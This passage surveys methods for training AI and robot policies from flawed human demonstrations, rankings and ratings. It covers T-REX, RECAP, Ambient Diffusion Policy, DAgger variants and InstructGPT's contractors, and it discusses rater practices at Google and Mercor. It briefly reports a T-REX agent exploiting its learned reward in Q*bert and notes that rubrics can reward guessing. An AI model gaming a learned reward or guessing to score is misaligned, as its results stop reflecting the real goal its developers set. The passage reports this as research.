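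REALM also gives a model no way to express doubt. It uses the expertise values only during training, and the finished model always picks one of the options. The evaluation measured how often the model was right, but not whether its confidence matched its accuracy.

Other researchers have worked with written answers without estimating who is reliable. *RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses several models to spot training answers that are probably wrong, writes replacements with the help of relevant examples, and keeps only those in which the model is confident. It judges each answer separately, so a contractor's past errors don't affect how it treats their next answer.

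The nearest extension of expertise estimates to free text is *RE-PO*, by Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025). It weights the people who compare written answers, not the people who write them. If the model thinks that the preferred answer is better with probability p, and the rater's reliability is η, then the probability that the rater's choice is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

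If a rater has a reliability of 0.9 and the model gives their choice a probability p of only 0.05, w is about 0.32. Training then raises p towards 0.32, while ordinary training would push it towards 1. If the rater's reliability is below one half, w is smaller than p, so training lowers p. Because a comparison has only two possible outcomes, this method can treat an unreliable rater's choice as evidence for the other option, whereas REALM can only ignore an unreliable annotator's labels.

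Cao and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a collection of comparisons by 227 people. They trained Llama 3 8B with and without the reliability estimates, and had another model compare Llama's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. With the estimates, Llama's length-adjusted win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 28.8% to 31.8%.

These gains may not come mainly from knowing who made each comparison. Another dataset had no record of the raters, so the researchers treated all its comparisons as coming from one person. The win rate still rose by 3.3 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral. With a single reliability value, the method can discount only the comparisons that the model rates as unlikely.

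It therefore depends on a starting model with mostly sound judgement, as REALM did on PIQA. Cao and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models and warn that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

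## Robots that keep the failures and are told which they are

Filtering discards poor attempts and weighting gives them less influence, but a failed attempt contains information about what the task requires. A learner can use that information if someone judges how good each attempt was. Judging usually takes less skill than performing. For example, a person who plays a video game badly can often tell which of two games went better.

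*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method built on this idea. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal behind a set of demonstrations as a reward for each situation, then trains an agent to collect that reward. Most such methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations appear nearly optimal, so poor demonstrations produce a poor agent. T-REX instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others.

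### Rewards learned from ranked attempts

In T-REX, a neural network r̂ gives a number to each situation s, and the sum of these numbers over an attempt τ is its predicted score, J(τ). For every pair in which attempt τ_j ranks above attempt τ_i, the network pays a penalty:

$$L = \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\Big(1 + e^{\,J(\tau_i) - J(\tau_j)}\Big)$$

If the network predicts scores of 2 for the worse attempt and 3 for the better one, the penalty is 0.31, equivalent to giving the correct ranking a probability of 0.73. A reward of zero everywhere would make any demonstration look optimal, but it receives a penalty of 0.69 on every pair, so the rankings rule it out.

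For Atari video games, the researchers used 12 demonstrations per game, mostly from half-trained game-playing programs, and ranked them by true score. These give only 66 pairs, so for most games the researchers cut 6,000 pairs of short clips from the demonstrations and assumed that the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration was better. They hid the score display from the network. A reinforcement learning agent then played 50 million frames to maximise the reward the network predicted. The table gives the best of three training runs. The cloning method had to infer the demonstrators' actions from the screen.

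| Game | Best demonstration | Cloning | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In Space Invaders, the network gave its highest reward to a screen with no aliens left, although no demonstration had got that far. It had apparently learned that fewer aliens are better, which remained true beyond the range of the demonstrations.

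The extrapolation fails when progress is less uniform. T-REX scored 0 in Hero, a maze game with several objectives. With demonstrations by human novices, it far outscored the best novice in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. But it did worse than the best novice in two games that involve mazes, scoring 0 to the novice's 2,600 in Montezuma's Revenge and 551 to 1,360 in Ms Pacman. In a simulation of a four-legged robot, T-REX covered a distance of 7.3, while the best demonstration covered 54.6.

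A high score doesn't prove that the network inferred the right goal, either. In Q*bert, its predictions followed the true scores poorly, and the agent got most of its points from a trick that no demonstration contained, repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. This exploit happened to raise the real score, but Gao worried that exploits of learned rewards often don't.

Brown and colleagues also had crowd workers compare videos of the programs' games, with six judgments per pair. The majority agreed with the true scores on 88% of the pairs in Breakout but only 59% in Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, including Beam Rider, where the workers were right only 63% of the time, but its score in Enduro fell to almost nothing. Judges can therefore make many mistakes, but they need some competence.

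### A robot that labels its own actions

A real robot can't practise for 50 million frames. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, has a method that needs hundreds of attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. Their training method, RECAP, works as follows:

1. Train a policy on demonstrations and let the robot attempt the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert operator takes over to correct a mistake.
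2. Train a second network, the value function V, to predict how an attempt will turn out from what the robot observes. In successful attempts, the target is minus the number of steps remaining. In failed ones, it is a large negative number.
3. Use V to calculate whether each action led to more progress than expected.
4. Add the words "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if the result is above a threshold set for the task, and "Advantage: negative" if it is not. Actions by the expert operator always get the positive label.
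5. Train the policy to imitate all the actions, good and bad, with their labels. When the robot works, always give it the positive label.

The researchers can repeat the cycle with the improved policy. The third step uses the formula

$$A(o_t,a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where o is what the robot observes, N is the number of steps to look ahead, and the reward r is −1 for each step before the end. Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the prediction. If it dropped the shirt in the meantime and the new prediction is 120, the advantage is −50 − 120 + 100 = −70.

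The policy still learns by imitation, so it learns the bad actions too, but it learns them under a different label. By Bayes' rule, an ideal imitator that receives the positive label would act according to

$$\pi(a \mid \text{positive}, o) = \pi(a \mid o)\,\frac{P(\text{positive} \mid a, o)}{P(\text{positive} \mid o)}$$

An ideal imitator of the Can-Paired recordings without labels would throw away half of the cans. If labels marked every throw as negative, it would place every can.

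Correct rewards for those recordings did not help BCQ, where one overestimated value could determine the robot's action. RECAP's value function only sorts recorded actions into two groups, so its errors are probably less damaging.

### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making a double espresso with a commercial machine, and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. The most informative baseline was the same model trained on demonstrations alone. Compared with that baseline, practice with RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and cut failures by about half on espresso and on the harder laundry task, measured with button-up shirts. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the button-up shirts. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

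Two rounds of 300 attempts, with no expert corrections, raised successes per hour at folding T-shirts and shorts by 50%. The box task needed more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Its successes per hour fell after the first round, then reached twice the starting level after the second.

These gains come from both the labels and the extra practice data. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained other policies on the same T-shirt data. One method weighted each action by its advantage instead of labelling it, a soft form of filtering. The resulting robot succeeded at a reasonable rate but was much slower. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, also fell far short of RECAP. On this task, labelling bad actions worked better than giving them less weight.

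RECAP can also remove a specific error. The researchers laid a T-shirt in a position from which the baseline often folded it wrongly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. It needed some correct folds among its attempts, because the labels can only favour actions that a person or the robot has tried. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot does little deliberate exploration and relies on chance and human corrections to find new solutions.

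The corrections are also where an incompetent demonstrator could do the most harm. Labelling them all as positive assumes that operators always correct well, but the researchers concede that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. If a novice's correction made the situation worse, the policy would still learn it as a good action.

### Quality as part of the instruction

A successor, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), uses human ratings of quality more directly. It trains one general model on demonstrations, failures and attempts by earlier robots, including those trained with RECAP. Annotators rated each attempt from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches that contained mistakes. The model's input includes the rating, the mistake label and the attempt's duration. When the robot performs a task, the input specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes and a duration shorter than that of about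 85% of the recorded attempts.

This general model performed about as well as the separate models RECAP produced for each task, and it completed more boxes and more of the harder laundry per hour. A version trained without the quality information did worse on all of these tasks, especially in speed.

Another experiment tested whether labels can replace filtering. The researchers sorted human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations and on the full set, with and without labels. Adding the worse demonstrations could lower performance when there were no labels, but with labels, performance kept improving as the data grew, even though average quality fell. The harm from poor demonstrations therefore depends partly on whether the policy receives any sign that they are poor.

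A rating of 5 refers only to the best attempts in the data, while T-REX's learned reward can keep rising beyond them. Ai and colleagues can push the policy somewhat further by calculating its movements with and without the quality information and exaggerating the difference. Amin and colleagues warn that strong exaggeration can make a robot's movements aggressive.

### Poor demonstrations at selected noise levels

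A demonstrator can do one thing well and another badly in the same attempt, or even in the same stretch of it, and a single label can hide the difference. A novice may choose the right route but follow it with a shaky hand. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing when a diffusion policy learns from each demonstration.

To train a diffusion policy, developers take a recorded sequence of movements A₀, add random noise Z, and train the network to recover the original:

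$$A_t = A_0 + \sigma_t Z$$

The noise level σ_t varies across training examples. Heavy noise hides small movements, so the network learns the overall route. With light noise, the route is already visible, and the network learns fine details such as how to grip. This works because most of the variation in robot movements is slow and smooth, which the researchers found in all the data sets they examined.

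The method uses good demonstrations at every noise level, but poor ones only above one level, below another, or both. Data from poor demonstrators help at high noise if their plans are sound, and at low noise if their plans are wrong but their grip is good. To find the level above which to use poor demonstrations, a developer can train a classifier to tell good movements from poor ones and add noise until it no longer can.

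The table compares success rates for three ways of using the data. "Mixed" means training on everything with the best weights the researchers found.

| Test | Good demonstrations only (%) | Mixed (%) | Ambient (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot in a maze | 57.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Robot arm among obstacles | 46.0 | 59.9 | 65.9 |
| Sorting blocks by colour | 61.0 | 22.7 | 93.3 |

In the maze experiment, the researchers had 50 smooth demonstrations and 5,000 jittery ones. A robot trained on the mixture learned the maze but also copied the jitter. The Ambient policy learned the maze equally well and moved about twice as smoothly, by a measure based on acceleration.

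In the block-sorting test, all 200 poor demonstrations put the red and blue blocks in the wrong bins, and only 50 demonstrations were right. A vote among the demonstrators would therefore have chosen the wrong bins. The robot trained on the mixed data placed 87% of the blocks but put only 26% of those in the correct bin. The Ambient policy, which used the wrong demonstrations only at low noise, placed 95% of the blocks and sorted 98% of those correctly. It still did better when the researchers gave both policies a label for the sorting direction.

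They then combined a few dozen good demonstrations with data from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of recordings from many robots. On average, the Ambient policies built block towers up to 33% taller than the mixed policy did and 84% taller than a policy trained on good demonstrations alone. At clearing a table, the best Ambient policy beat the mixed one by 12%. With 20 trials per policy, smaller differences could be due to chance.

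The method requires someone to divide the data into good and poor beforehand. It also doesn't yet handle differences in what the robots observe, only in how they move. Finding noise thresholds can take a lot of compute, because the classifier sometimes gives worse thresholds than trial and error.

### Corrections while the learner drives

Expert takeovers like those in RECAP have a longer history. A driver who never drifts towards the edge of the road gives a learner no examples of how to get back. DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced in 2011, addresses this by letting the learner drive. The expert supplies the action they would take in each situation the learner reaches, and the developer retrains the policy on the old and new data together. A weighted coin toss at each moment can decide whether the car follows the expert or the learner.

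Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this suits programs better than people. When a human driver's steering only sometimes takes effect, the driver perceives a lag and tends to overcorrect, so the procedure can turn a competent driver into a poor demonstrator. In their human-gated version, the driver takes over when they see danger, keeps full control until the car is safe, and then hands it back. Only the stretches the human drives enter the training data.

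Kelly and colleagues trained policies to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road, starting from 10,000 recorded actions and adding as many as 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated policy learned faster and more steadily than the others. Standard DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had more control. In tests with a real car and simulated obstacles, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Standard DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and the human-gated policy did neither. They caution that the real-car test was too small for firm conclusions.

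The researchers also used the takeovers to identify when the learner was likely to drive badly. The policy was a group of networks, and they measured its uncertainty by how much the networks' outputs varied. They set a threshold at the average uncertainty during the later takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started below the threshold and 7.5 when it started above it. A car could use such a threshold to decide when to hand over control, much as a language model abstains, though Kelly and colleagues left that for future work. Because the threshold comes from the learner's own driving, it avoids the problem with a contractor's hedges, which reflect only what the contractor doesn't know.

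### When the expert slips at random

Corrections on the learner's own attempts cost more than recordings, so they need to bring some benefit. With a faultless expert they may not. Foster, Block and Misra also proved that in the worst case no method that consults the expert during training does better, provided the network can represent the expert. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, with Block again among them, show that this changes when the expert makes mistakes. Their expert follows

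$$\pi^{*}_{\eta}(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^{*}(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s)$$

At each step, the expert follows the good policy π* with probability 1 − η and otherwise slips, sampling an action from the distribution ν. The learner has to match π* without ever observing it directly. The researchers assume that π* belongs to Π, the set of policies the learner can represent.

For learning from recordings, they first assume that the learner even knows η and ν. The number of recordings it needs in the worst case still grows in proportion to

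$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon}$$

where H is the number of steps in the task and ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. For a task of 100 steps, the first factor is about 190 if the expert slips 5% of the time and nearly eight billion at 20%. One slip can lead into situations that the good policy would never reach, and the rest of that recording then teaches nothing about the right path. At a 5% slip rate, only 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain no slip.

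If the learner acts and the expert advises at every step, a slip spoils one piece of advice but doesn't change where the attempt goes next. The number of attempts then grows at most with the square of H. It doesn't depend on H at all if π* always chooses the same action in the same situation and the slips meet one condition:

$$\alpha(1+\rho) < 1$$

Here α is an upper limit on the slip rate, and ρ is the largest probability that ν gives to any single action. The learner doesn't need to know η or ν in this case. The condition can be rearranged as αρ < 1 − α, so the most common slip must be rarer than the right action. The chess models' vote had the same requirement. If 70 of the hundred contractors all give the same wrong answer, αρ is 0.7 and 1 − α is 0.3, so the guarantee fails. If 70 are wrong but no more than 21 give the same wrong answer, αρ is at most 0.21 and the guarantee holds. Online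 advice therefore helps with independent errors but not when one shared error dominates.

### The same idea in language models

For language models, this kind of training is called on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, the teacher assigns probabilities for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the version that Sriraman and colleagues propose, the student always chooses its most probable token when writing these answers. Standard versions sample tokens at random, which adds the student's mistakes to the teacher's.

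In one test, small models learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 step by step. The teacher had a 20% chance of making an error at each token, and after its first error it produced only random tokens. Models trained with the new method reached perfect accuracy, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning or standard distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. In a test on school maths problems, a 1-billion-parameter teacher answered at a sampling temperature of 4 and got none right. A model trained with one variant of the new method still learned to solve some of the problems, while those trained with fine-tuning or standard distillation solved none.

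A student can surpass a teacher that has zero accuracy when sampled at a high temperature, because temperature doesn't change which token is most probable. The teacher's probabilities still contain the knowledge, even though its samples reflect it badly. By contrast, a contractor who sincerely believes a wrong date would give the same date if asked again.

Noise is only one explanation for the success of online training. *Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* finds that the advantage depends on whether the student can represent the expert's policy. When it can, learning from recordings is enough to match the expert on reasoning tasks. On the maths problems, the student had only about a quarter as many parameters as the teacher, which may explain why every online method beat fine-tuning when the teacher was clean.

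Corrections are harder to collect when a language model works through a long task, such as fixing a program. Scale AI's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* points out that DAgger's single corrected steps don't form a complete attempt that a developer could check with software tests. Consulting the expert at every step is also expensive.

Sriraman and colleagues' student isn't told which pieces of advice are slips. A closer equivalent of the robot labels would be to put "correct" or "wrong" before each contractor's answer in the training data, and always ask the trained model for a correct answer. On the hard question that thirty of the hundred contractors got right, the best-fitting model would then give the right answer a probability of 1 instead of 0.3. On new questions beyond its knowledge, it would probably still guess without hedging, because every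 answer labelled "correct" in its training data was a plain statement. Asking for a correct answer doesn't supply the missing fact, and it doesn't give the model another way to reply, as an "I don't know" label would.

Putting the label after the answer should affect confidence more. The model would learn to predict whether an answer is correct, and its loss would be lowest if it gave "correct" a 30% probability for answers that are right 30% of the time. The labels would need to cover the model's own answers, as RECAP's cover the robot's own attempts, because a model and a contractor make different mistakes. Damani and colleagues' reward for stated confidence works similarly, but uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation. It greatly improved calibration while barely reducing accuracy.

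## Who may write the answers: contractors, raters and experts

Filters, weights and labels deal with poor answers after someone has written them. A developer can also choose beforehand who writes the answers, or let people answer only the questions they know something about. OpenAI chose its writers carefully for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, but it looked for tact and good judgement more than knowledge.

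### Forty contractors

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors wrote the answers used for supervised fine-tuning and ranked the models' answers to provide training data for a reward model.

Applicants went through four checks:

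- They marked which texts were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared these marks with their own.
- They ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again measured agreement.
- They wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They stated for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

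The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement and an average score of 6. None of the checks tested knowledge of medicine, law or any other subject. Of the nineteen contractors who answered a survey, just over half had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 37% had a master's and none had a doctorate.

The fine-tuning training set contained about 13,000 prompts. The contractors wrote some of these, and the rest came from customers trying out earlier models. Among the customer prompts used for the reward model, 46% were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story, and 12% were open questions.

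The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when producing training data, and truthfulness above helpfulness in the final evaluations. They also generally told contractors to skip evaluations that needed expertise they lacked, but this rule applied to judging answers. A contractor who had to write a helpful answer on an unfamiliar subject would have had little reason to write "I don't know".

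### Fewer false answers, but hardly more right ones

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 announcement of the results, reports that GPT-3, the base model, made up information 41.4% of the time. The rate was 7.8% for the model trained only on the contractors' answers and 17.2% for InstructGPT, which also went through reinforcement learning.

Copying contractors therefore doesn't necessarily make a model make things up more often. But the test used tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains everything the answer needs. Such tasks involve hardly any competence gap, because a contractor can summarise an article properly without knowing the subject, and the model has the same article to work from.

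TruthfulQA is a better test of how the models responded when they didn't know the answer. Many of its 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, invite a common misconception. Automatic graders judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The table restates Ouyang and colleagues' results for the largest models. For the results in the lower half, the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

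| Model | Told to decline if unsure | True and informative (%) | True but uninformative (%) | False (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | No | 25.1 | 3.3 | 71.6 |
| Contractors' answers only | No | 27.1 | 24.4 | 48.5 |
| InstructGPT | No | 68.9 | 2.3 | 28.8 |
| GPT-3 | Yes | 24.2 | 19.6 | 56.2 |
| Contractors' answers only | Yes | 20.6 | 64.6 | 14.8 |
| InstructGPT | Yes | 31.5 | 29.5 | 39.0 |

Fine-tuning on the contractors' answers cut false answers by 23 points, but nearly all of these became uninformative rather than right. When prompted to decline if unsure, the model gave false answers only 15% of the time, but its share of right answers also fell by about six points. Gekhman and colleagues got a similar tradeoff by relabelling unknown questions. So this model still abstained readily when asked, even after learning to copy contractors.

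Reinforcement learning sometimes produced too much hedging. When InstructGPT was asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it generated a list of possible outcomes and a claim that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. By contrast, the reward models in Ulmer and colleagues' survey penalised hedges, so how much a model learns to hedge seems to depend a good deal on the raters' instructions.

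InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it cited theories held by "some experts", though it added that there was no hard evidence for them. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. Schulman, one of the paper's authors, later recommended adding challenges to false premises, among other things, to demonstrations.

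The researchers trained the model on the contractors' answers 16 times over. The loss on held-out answers stopped improving after the first pass, but longer training raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. The extra passes could have harmed the model's knowledge, since long fine-tuning made models less accurate in Gekhman and colleagues' later experiments. People rating the answers for overall quality might not have noticed a similar drop in accuracy.

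None of these results isolates the effect of the contractors' ignorance. OpenAI didn't train a comparison model on answers by people who knew the subjects. The comparison with GPT-3 combines several effects, because fine-tuning also taught the model to follow instructions and keep to the text in the prompt. Researchers would need to know which of the contractors' answers were wrong, and which of the facts in them GPT-3 had already learned, to separate these effects.

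OpenAI's contractors may also have needed less knowledge than one would expect. OpenAI says the training unlocked abilities that GPT-3 already had. This training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, and had a limited ability to teach the model anything new. On this view, the contractors mainly had to show the model what a good reply looks like.

### Writers who keep to what they know

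The controlled evidence about restricting writers to their own subjects comes from Abreu and colleagues, who also ran the simulation of 100 writers described earlier. They took the structure of a large set of facts from Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, and replaced the names with fictional ones so that none of the facts could have appeared in GPT-2's earlier training data. They made each false belief by swapping one name for another of the same type, such as one country for another. The writers produced short paragraphs of plain statements, and the researchers tested how many facts the trained model completed correctly.

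In that earlier baseline simulation, every writer wrote about every subject, and the model did well only if the writers' errors were independent. To remove this requirement, the researchers turned to what they call skill selection, which means the model should get its answers on a subject mostly from people who know it.

For two writers, a and b, they prove a condition that must hold if a model that copies them exactly is to outperform both:

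$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x)\big)\Big] > 0$$

Here x is a question, r_x(f_a) is the average reward for answering it as writer a would, and g(a|x) is the share of the training text on that question that comes from a. The first bracket is positive where a is the better writer, and the second is positive where a writes more. The average of their product is positive if, on the whole, writers write more on the questions where they are better.

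The proof is short. On question x, the model earns a mixture of the two writers' rewards, weighted by how much each wrote. To beat a on average, it needs

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[g(b\mid x)\,(r_x(f_b)-r_x(f_a))\big] > 0$$

and to beat b it needs the same with the letters exchanged. Adding the two inequalities gives the condition.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical questions correctly, a doctor does the reverse, and a test has equal numbers of each. Both score 60%. If each writes half the text on each subject, a model that copies them perfectly also scores 60%, consistent with Zhang and colleagues' proof that copying alone can't beat the best demonstrator. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%, even without low-temperature sampling.

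The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer knew more than the doctor about both subjects, any text by the doctor would lower the copy's score, even if the doctor wrote mostly about medicine.

### How strict the restriction has to be

In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each writer a level of expertise s in each cluster, equal to the chance that any one of the writer's beliefs there was true. When a fact came up, the writer included it with probability

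$$p = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)$$

At α = 0, writers state everything they believe, whether or not they know the subject. At α = 1, writers with no expertise in a cluster never write about it. The researchers tested values of α from 0.8 to 1, with writers who each knew 1% or 10% of all the facts.

With enough writers, the model came close to perfect accuracy at both levels of knowledge. Its accuracy rose consistently with α, that is, as writers kept more strictly to what they knew.

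The experiment tests a narrow range of α. Even at α = 0.8, a writer is five times as likely to include a fact from a subject they know fully as one from a subject they know nothing about. The experiment therefore compares only degrees of strict restriction, and doesn't include writers who ignore the limits of their knowledge. The baseline doesn't include them either, because its writers each knew 20% of the facts.

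To calculate the effect of strictness, suppose each writer knows either everything or nothing about a subject. The table gives the share of written answers that would be right, which is also how often a model that copied the writers exactly would be right.

| Writers who know the subject | α = 0 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 9% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 36% | 53% | 92% | 100% |
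| 30% | 30% | 68% | 81% | 98% | 100% |

The right answer can win a vote with only 5% of the text if the wrong answers are all different, but it needs more than half if everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. For the hundred contractors, thirty of whom were right, α would then have to be above 0.57. If only one writer in a hundred knows the subject, α would have to be about 0.99, so even a few careless non-experts could outvote the expert.

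Abreu and colleagues present skill selection as the remedy for shared misconceptions. But the false beliefs in this experiment also appear to vary from writer to writer, since the researchers created them with the same kind of swap as in the baseline. If so, voting may have corrected some of the errors, and the experiment is a weaker test of shared errors than its motivation suggests.

The setting is artificial in other ways too. The data are synthetic, GPT-2 is a tiny model by 2026 standards, and the writers' expertise follows the boundaries between clusters. Because the facts are fictional, the model never has more accurate information than its writers. The test measures only how many facts the model gets right, so it doesn't show what happens to the model's confidence on questions no writer covered.

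In another experiment, they tested whether a model can combine what different experts know. Each writer knew a single cluster of facts and never wrote anything false. The test questions required two facts from different clusters, so no writer could have answered them. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model got 34% right, while a shortcut based on how often names occur together got 20%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60%. At least in this small world, then, restricting writers to their specialities doesn't limit the model to questions that one of them could answer.

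### Google's raters and the rule about skipping

In December 2024, Google changed its rule on specialized prompts for the contractors who rate answers by Gemini, its chatbot. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. The news site TechCrunch obtained the internal guidelines, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes both versions. The old rule told contractors who lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to "please skip this task". The new one read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge."

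Contractors now had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that they could still skip a task only if the prompt or response was missing, or if the content was harmful and needed special consent forms. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified.

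Google replied that raters judge style, format and other things as well as content, in a statement printed in full in Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). It added that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. Google also told Engadget that the change should not necessarily affect accuracy, since raters were to judge only what they understood.

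These contractors rated answers and did not write them, so Gemini was not learning to copy their mistakes. If Google used the ratings only to measure Gemini's quality, as its reply implies, the main risk was that the ratings would be misleading. Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers gave misleading ratings of this kind to models that imitated ChatGPT.

Google's defence is partly reasonable. Someone who knows no cardiology can tell whether an answer about the heart is well organised and replies to the question. But if one overall score combines that judgement with a judgement of the facts, a clear, fluent answer with the wrong dose would get a good score.

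The note could solve much of this problem by marking the rating as a non-expert's. An analyst could then use the rating for style and ignore it for accuracy, much as weighting methods give less influence to unreliable annotators. Such a rating might be more useful than an empty record from a skipped task. But someone qualified would still have to check the facts, and the old rule made it more likely that the task would reach such a person.

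### Professionals for hire

By 2025, AI companies were paying large sums for people with professional experience. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform, became one of the main suppliers. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025, and its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or an average of about $130 each.

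In a 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza describes how one of them, a writer he calls Katya, got the work after losing her content marketing job to automation. An AI interviewer asked her detailed questions about her CV, which checked her background more directly than any of OpenAI's four tests in 2022. She then joined several hundred people who were making up questions for a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

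That project ended within days. Katya's next assignment was to rate conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English. Companies that hire professionals may therefore still give them work outside their field. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a mixed pool of laid-off office workers, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

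Writing the lists of criteria, known as rubrics, has become a large part of the work. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of Dzieza's feature, AI companies had found that training on people's ratings made chatbots good at sounding clever but not reliable enough. Software was an exception, because a computer can check whether a program runs, so a model can improve by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so the companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their field looks like.

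*Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview with Mercor's co-founder, covers the same change. It discusses why AI labs need rubrics more than raw text and why Mercor pays poets $150 an hour.

### What changes when experts write criteria

A model trained on an expert's written answers may copy them without having the knowledge behind them, as Gao and Schulman argued. Developers can instead use a rubric to score the model's own attempts. The model can then earn points with whatever knowledge it has, and it isn't pushed towards a sentence that only an expert had grounds to write.

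A rubric can still encourage guessing. Suppose a tax adviser gives two points for naming the right form, one for the right deadline and one for clear prose. A model that doesn't know the form loses nothing by naming a likely one. If the adviser takes away two points for a wrong form, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% sure. A tax expert won't necessarily think of this calculation, which is the same one as in the contractors' question.

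Errors in a rubric could also do more damage than errors in an answer. If the adviser writes one answer with the wrong deadline, that is one example among thousands, but if the rubric has the wrong deadline, every attempt with the right one loses a point and reinforcement learning will steadily favour the mistake. Nobody else can correct the error unless several people write or review the criteria, as they did on Katya's project.

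### Does a more expert writer make a better model?

The obvious way to test whether the writers' expertise matters is to fine-tune the same model twice, once on experts' answers and once on non-experts' answers to the same questions. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for written answers. REALM's simulated annotators differed in accuracy, but they chose answers from fixed lists. Wen and colleagues compared human labels with the model's own labels but did not compare experts with non-experts.

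Related work suggests that the result would depend on what the model already knows. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on more factual answers doesn't necessarily make a model more factual. It traces part of the problem to new knowledge and unfamiliar text in the training data, which can encourage a model to make things up. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' result that correct answers to unfamiliar questions teach a model to guess.

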